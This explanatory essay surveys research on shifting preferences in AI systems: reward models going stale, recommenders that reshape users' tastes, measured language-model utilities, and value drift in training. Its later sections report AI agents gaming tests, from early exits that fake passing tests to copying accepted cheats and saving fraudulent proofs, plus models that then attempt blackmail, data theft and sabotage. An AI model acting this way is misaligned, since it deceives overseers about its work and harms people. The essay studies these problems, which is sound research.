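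*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model can go out of date as the language model changes, even if it had unlimited training data. Suppose people always like answers of about 200 words best, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. If all the answers in its training data are 50 to 150 words long, it will correctly learn that longer is better in that range. The language model then starts writing 400-word answers. If developers retrain the reward model only on answers of more than 200 words, it will correctly learn that shorter is better in that range, and the language model may go back to 50-word answers.

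The learned utility therefore changes while the language model is being trained to maximise it. Wolf and colleagues kept the gold model constant, so their successive reward models were estimates of one fixed utility function, like the shopper's successive estimates of how much she likes bananas. But the language model's answers determine which comparisons people make next, so its behaviour can affect what the next reward model learns, as with the model that recommended a particular brand.

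A better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a language model trained on a worse one. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same language model from round to round, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original language model each round avoided the problem but discarded anything useful the model had learned in earlier rounds. Brown and Young's agents also kept old preferences after their reward function had changed.

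## A recommender system that changes what its users want

A reward model can go out of date because a language model starts writing new kinds of answers. It can also go out of date because people's preferences change, possibly because of the AI itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). One of their main examples is a recommender system, the program that chooses what appears in someone's video or news feed.

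Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues use a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

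gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action a. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The shopper's θ was constant, so she only had to find out what it was. A recommender might know a user's θ perfectly and still have to decide whether to change it.

### Two days of news or clickbait

Suppose a system can show a user either news or clickbait on each of two days. She starts out preferring news, but after each day she prefers whatever the system showed her that day.

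| | A day of news | A day of clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| While she prefers news | 5 | 2 |
| While she prefers clickbait | 1 | 9 |

The user is easier to satisfy once she prefers clickbait, because the system can then earn 9 a day instead of 5. We can score each plan by her preferences at the start, on each day, or after the second day.

| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
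|---|---|---|---|
| News, news | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| News, clickbait | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Clickbait, news | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Clickbait, clickbait | 4 | 11 | 18 |

News on both days is the best plan by her initial preferences. Clickbait on both days is the best plan by her current and final preferences, though she would have rated it lowest at the start. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no plan is best by every reward function the person might come to have, as is the case here. The young Russian faced a similar choice about his own later self, but here a company's software is choosing for someone else.

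We can't choose a column from the numbers alone. Suppose we replace news with an evening of television and clickbait with an evening run, so the user comes to love running. The table stays the same, but many people would now want the system to influence her. The middle column also adds a 2 from one reward function to a 9 from another, which requires a common scale. A company can get one by counting minutes of use, but a minute of clickbait may not be worth as much to her as a minute of news.

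### How training methods choose a column

Developers who assume that preferences are constant still choose a column, because they have to collect feedback at some particular time.

If they count clicks as the user makes them, they are using her current preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning generally do this. Such a system has an incentive to influence the user if it plans over enough days. Over n days, constant clickbait scores 2 + 9(n − 1) and constant news scores 5n, so clickbait is ahead by 1 after two days and by 113 after thirty. For a class of simple problems in which preferences change permanently, Carroll and colleagues prove that if influence raises the long-run average reward, it is always the best plan over a long enough period.

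Feedback given afterwards reflects the user's final preferences, so it rewards the system even more for influencing her. Her dislike of clickbait on the first day no longer counts, because she has stopped disliking it by the time she gives feedback. Even when the system plans for only one day, clickbait scores 9 and news scores 5. Learning from either current or final feedback is riggable, like the child's choice of parent, because the system affects which version of the user gives the feedback.

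Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of language models from human feedback to the final column. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have changed the rater's mind, for instance through flattery or a confident tone. This comparison treats each word or part of a word as a separate step. If a step is a whole reply, the same training looks short-sighted instead, because it rewards the model only for its next reply. In either case, training gives the model an incentive to influence the rater, who may not be the user.

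A system that learns from early demonstrations, or from what people say they want before it starts acting, favours their initial preferences. It has no direct reward for changing the user, and in the example it shows her news. But it can lock her preferences in. If the developers had first asked her after a week of clickbait, the system would keep showing her clickbait and would draw her back to it if she began to prefer news. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its reward from a patient who endorsed unhealthy habits of thought might encourage those habits long after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

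Serving someone's initial preferences can even require changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimises for his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he is.

Designers can weaken the incentive for some kinds of influence by making the system look less far ahead. In the two-day example, a system that counts only today's clicks shows news, because 5 is more than 2. But other kinds of influence raise the score immediately and do harm later. Suppose honest headlines score 6 each day, while a misleading headline scores 8 today but makes the reader trust the site less, so that each later day scores 3. A system that looks one day ahead uses the misleading headline. A system that looks two days ahead doesn't, because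 the misleading headline scores 8 + 3 = 11 over two days and honest headlines score 12. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Many recommenders just pick the item with the highest predicted score, and even a system that seems this short-sighted may gradually learn to plan over six months. This can happen if the score predicts whether the user will still be a customer in six months and the developers keep retraining the predictor on the results.

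### When every version of the user must approve

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Their most cautious one, ParetoUD, accepts a plan only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction by the system. The system then picks an acceptable plan that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another. It doesn't need a common scale, because it never compares one version's scores with another's.

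In the example, suppose doing nothing means showing a plain list of the latest posts, which is worth 4 a day to either version of the user. Doing nothing then scores 8 over two days.

| Plan | Judged by the version that prefers news | Judged by the version that prefers clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 8 |
| News on both days | 10 | 2 |
| One day of each | 7 | 10 |
| Clickbait on both days | 4 | 18 |

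Compared with doing nothing, every plan leaves one of the two versions of the user worse off, and mixing in a day of the plain list doesn't help. So the system does nothing, although the user wants news and the system could provide it. It rules out showing her news because that would be worse for the version of her that prefers clickbait, even though that version won't exist unless the system creates it.

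The criterion sometimes allows plans other than inaction. If the plain list were worth only 3 a day, inaction would score 6 and both versions would accept one day of each. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both think remaining undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Agreement becomes less likely as the number of possible versions grows. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction will often be the only acceptable plan, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

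Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this criterion would often lead to inaction in practice, because inaction always passes the test. That explanation is incomplete, because the system still rejects inaction if another acceptable plan is better for one version and no worse for the rest. The system chooses inaction when disagreement between the versions rules out the alternatives. Kanwal and Tran's broader point doesn't depend on this explanation. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and that influence isn't bad in itself, so designers have to decide which changes are acceptable.

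They propose that a system should maximise its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, within five limits:

- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between her momentary wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- Reflective endorsement: she should not regret too much when she looks back at the end.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
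- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement would not prevent the clickbait plan, because the user approves of it by the end, but bounded influence might. Suppose her preferences lie on a scale from 0 (news) to 1 (clickbait), with a baseline of 0. Kanwal and Tran cap her distance from the baseline on each day and also the sum of those distances over time. The daily cap limits how far she can ever move, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. Under the cap on the sum, a shift of 0.1 that lasts ten days counts as much as a complete conversion to clickbait that lasts one day. Even a small lasting change, such as a new interest in history, would eventually exceed that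 cap.

Designers would also have to choose the baseline, the size of each limit and a way to measure preferences, all of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

### Experiments on social media feeds

A user may click on more clickbait than she did last year even if her tastes haven't changed. The system may have learned a taste she already had, or stopped showing her anything else. Experimenters can get better evidence of whether a system changes users' tastes by randomly assigning people to different systems and then asking everyone the same questions.

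For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party identification and affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, didn't change significantly.

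Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was off. This could explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes when they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Removing a feed doesn't reveal effects that last after it is gone. But the people who switched the algorithm on were also a different group from those who switched it off. They were among the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed, which was not X's default.

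Short exposure to partisan recommendations seems to have little effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and gave some people more partisan recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they found only limited effects and no detectable polarisation in the short term. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so these results don't rule out an effect over months.

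*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feeds designed to reduce polarisation would do so over a longer period. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Five alternative rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The extension didn't work on phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have a larger effect.

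### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

These experiments mostly measured political attitudes, but recommendations can also affect how much people say they enjoy something. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), "like" and "dislike" cues from a recommender changed people's ratings of songs, and the "dislike" cues had more effect when people trusted the system. However, a rating given just after a cue may not reflect a lasting change of taste.

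Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

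Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions were 5.83 points more interested in future AI companionship, after adjusting for their answers at the start. They were also sadder when conversations ended. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on people's interest in companionship a month later.

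The experiment suggests that repeated use can change what people want from a chatbot. Some of the 5.83 points may come from cold chatbots putting people off, since they were the comparison. The researchers also set the warmth themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a system trained for engagement would discover this strategy.

The two-day example used one number for how much the user values clickbait, but in this experiment wanting and liking moved in different directions. A company that measured only demand for companionship would conclude that the warm chatbot was succeeding, even though its advantage in ratings after each session was shrinking. Kirk and colleagues warn that developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, which overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

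## Language models whose preferences shift

A chatbot can change what its users want, and it may also have preferences of its own that change during training or use. Dewey's designers wrote down a utility function for the sandwich drone, but researchers have to infer one for a language model from its answers, much as an observer might infer the shopper's tastes from what she buys.

### A utility function from forced choices

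*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model saw two outcomes at a time and had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

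They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose property rights for AIs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the parrot has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The model should choose property rights with probability Φ(0.6/1) = 0.73. A computer adjusts the means and standard deviations until the formula matches the model's choices as closely as possible.

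The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The values that larger models gave to lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, although a low rating is not an attempt to resist retraining.

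Some of the fitted values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting U(N) = a ln N + b to the model's utility for N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, one life in country 1 has the same utility as e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in country 2.

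An exchange rate of ten can therefore reflect a strong bias or a slight one. Suppose the combined standard deviation is 1. If a is 1 and the gap in b is 2.3, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. If a is 0.1 and the gap is 0.23, the exchange rate is still ten, but the model makes that choice only 59% of the time. A slight bias can produce a shocking exchange rate if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

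### Wording, order and format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries but let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, which it did for every pair. The bias therefore had no effect on the model's answers when the model was free not to choose. The bias could still have been present, because the model may have learned that favouring a nationality is unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright.

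Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which removes some of the effect of option order but hides its cause. For example, a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent between all outcomes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that order still affected the choices of all the larger models it analysed, though less than those of smaller models.

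The best reply to such criticism would be that different measures of a model's preferences agree, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports some agreement. The study covered 56 models, according to Gioino (2026), and compared several measures of what a model treats as good or bad for it, including utilities with a zero point and the model's ratings of its own happiness. The measures agreed more in larger models, and models tried to end bad experiences when they could.

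Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found much less agreement. He asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, about 15 outcomes such as shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of human oversight. He used five question formats:

- a choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of the model's own choice
- a direct request for an exchange rate
- two versions of a game in which the model collects points until an unwelcome consequence becomes too severe, with severity given in numbers or in words

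Hung then compared the models' rankings of the outcomes. Differences between models that held across all formats had a variance of 0.028, and differences that depended on the format had a variance of 0.196, about 88% of the two combined. In simulated data where each model had one set of preferences for all formats, the format-dependent share averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%. Human oversight was the only outcome on which the differences between models were reliable enough to meet the usual standard for judging an individual case.

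The questions differ slightly between formats, so some disagreement in the results is reasonable. But a utility function is supposed to predict an agent's choices in all of them, and the rankings from the choice format and the points game were almost unrelated. Hung's main calculation also covers only five of the eight models, because the other three gave too few usable answers. Claude, for instance, refused 18% of the questions.

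Changing the setting where a model is deployed can also change its exchange rates, by a median factor of 2.47 in work by Trhlik and co-authors that Hung cites. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten into about 25 or 4.

### One ranking or several

A model can also be inconsistent within a single format. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, made three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. For example, if the original outcome is that a treatment eases a disease, a stronger version might be that it cures the disease. A model that prefers easing the disease to some other outcome should also prefer curing it to that outcome.

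A model passed the test for a given comparison if it never chose a stronger version of an outcome less often than a weaker one. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. If reversals were independent, a reversal chance of about 8% at each of the six steps would produce that pass rate. The models' choices generally followed the strength of the outcome, and when they compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time.

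Larger models weren't always more coherent. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54% of the time without it and 74% with it. GLM-4.5's pass rate, however, fell from 80% to 71% with reasoning.

Some inconsistency may come from a model having several rankings. Suppose it answers each question using one of three rankings, all equally likely: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its preferences may seem to change from one conversation to the next even though the mix of rankings stays constant.

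Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models. They asked, for example, whom a runaway car should hit. One model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They found that a single ranking with independent random noise couldn't explain such patterns, even when they held the wording and order constant. Several rankings often predicted the choices better than one. For the car dilemmas, predicting Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking, while predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's took nearly five.

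But the models were also inconsistent about which of two cities had more people. That question has a correct answer, so some of the inconsistency may come from how models make comparisons and not from conflicting values.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may not affect what a model works for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

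Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work written without one. Some consequences did affect their work. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that had no sponsor.

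The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have learned during training to avoid harmful causes in particular. Still, the result weakens the claim that the fitted utilities are goals. A person who prefers to save one group of animals over another might also write no better when promised a donation to her favourite group, but we would expect a strong goal to make some difference over thousands of comparisons.

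### Values, beliefs and habits

The same uncertainty arises when a model's answers change. Suppose a coding model used to report faulty tests and now writes code that cheats to pass them. It may have come to care less about honest work. Its values may be the same, but it may now believe that its users want code that passes by any means. Or it may only be repeating a pattern it has seen.

We can test for a changed belief by telling the model clearly that its users don't want cheating. If it stops cheating, even when it has reason to think nobody will check, a changed belief is the likely explanation. We can test for a habit by giving the model a task where the old trick doesn't work. A model that only repeats a pattern should fail to cheat, while one whose goal is to pass by any means should look for another trick. Neither test is conclusive, since the model may not believe us or may recognise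 that we are testing it.

### Stances through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through two stages of training, first on example answers to imitate and then on comparisons between answers. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics. Another model estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

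Most of the change came early in the imitation stage and depended on the examples. The WildChat set contains conversations between people and an older chatbot, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised a Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The Alpaca set consists of artificial exercises with mostly supportive answers. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 0.15 and barely raised its probability of giving a neutral one. Developers mainly use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

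Standard comparison data then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, although support on climate change rose by as much as 0.27 with one training method. The preferred and rejected answers in such data usually take similar positions and differ more in style, so they provide little training signal for changing a model's position. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers with opposite positions, one method raised support on immigration by 0.53. Another hardly changed it, probably because that method penalises a model for departing from its earlier behaviour.

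These experiments show changes in what models say. A model trained on WildChat may have become neutral about immigration, or it may have learned that chatbots are supposed to give balanced answers. To find out which, we could tell it that the user wants a frank opinion. If it then takes a side as often as it did before training, it has mainly learned what kind of answer to give. We could also give it a task whose result depends on its position, such as dividing a budget between two campaigns.

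Developers can also change a model's fitted utilities deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to make the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, including in situations it hadn't seen in training. So it did more than memorise answers, but it may have learned whose opinions to give without adopting them. Zhou and Ackerman's competition would be a useful further test if the model's original utilities had affected its work before the training.

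### When rewarded cheating spreads to other behaviour

Training a model on one narrow task can affect how it behaves on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, for example by making a program exit early so that its tests registered a pass. They tested versions of the model saved at different points in training. The tests included ordinary questions, chances to blackmail someone or steal data, and a realistic coding job that the model could sabotage.

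Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts per training step, its misconduct scores rose on all of these tests at once. Two already released Claude models showed no misconduct on the same tests. A habit of exiting programs early can't explain blackmail, so the model had learned something more general.

The researchers prevented much of this spread by adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. In their explanation, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the model had learned from its earlier training on text that cheating tends to go with other bad behaviour. Learning to cheat therefore also made it behave like the kind of AI that does such things, unless cheating was allowed and so did not imply other bad behaviour. The post objects that a change which depends on the wording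 of a prompt is not a real fix.

That is a fair worry about safety, but the result is still evidence about what the model learned. It earned reward for cheating either way, so the reward alone can't explain the blackmail. The model's interpretation of cheating also mattered. It may have formed a belief about the role it was supposed to play, or acquired the values that go with that role. Telling the model after training that its users want it to be honest should correct a mistaken belief about its role, but might not undo a change in its values, especially where the model thought it could avoid detection.

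### Cheating spreads between agents

A model's behavior can change a lot during use, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing special code to get around the tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete.

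Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submitted code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

One explanation is that the label changed what agents believed was allowed. Vaid produced some of the effect without showing agents any cheat. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this and saw an empty record. When the record also included an audit reversing the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%.

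But agents also learned how to cheat from the record. In another experiment, a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among single agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw a reviewed cheat went on to cheat. So a changed belief about what is allowed explains only part of the behaviour. An experiment could separate the two influences more fully by showing some agents how to cheat, others that cheating was accepted, and a third group both, with everything else the same.

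The cheating habit carried over to new problems only under some conditions. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat got a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no code carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

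Vaid didn't change the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If a model has values in its weights, those values stayed the same, and only the text it was responding to changed. This is closer to the traveller hearing her friend's report than to the nobleman losing his ideals. But a model that follows a rule only until it sees someone break it was never firmly committed to the rule, and testing agents one at a time could easily miss that.

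Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it encountered an accepted cheat. For an informal check in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code neither copied nor removed the cheat in any run. Vaid cites another study, by Hu and co-authors, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

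### Memory and further training

Agents that keep notes can carry a cheat from one task to the next. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were supposed to prove mathematical theorems. One found a way to get fraudulent proofs past the checker and saved the method in its memory for future runs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

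An agent can know a trick from its saved notes without wanting to use it. Deleting the note would show how much the agent's behavior depended on it. In Vaid's experiment, little of the cheating carried over through notes alone, but those agents passed on their notes only once. An agent that rereads and rewrites its notes for months might gradually turn "this was accepted" into a general rule.

Further training could make such changes last. If developers train a model on work that an automatic check has accepted, they may reward the cheats that got through, as in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. Later versions would then learn what people want from evidence the agents had produced, like the reward model that learned to favour a brand from its language model's answers. Vaid calls it an open problem whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set causes lasting misconduct.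 Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same accepted work, with the cheats removed for one copy, then erasing both copies' notes and giving them unfamiliar tasks with a clear instruction not to cheat.
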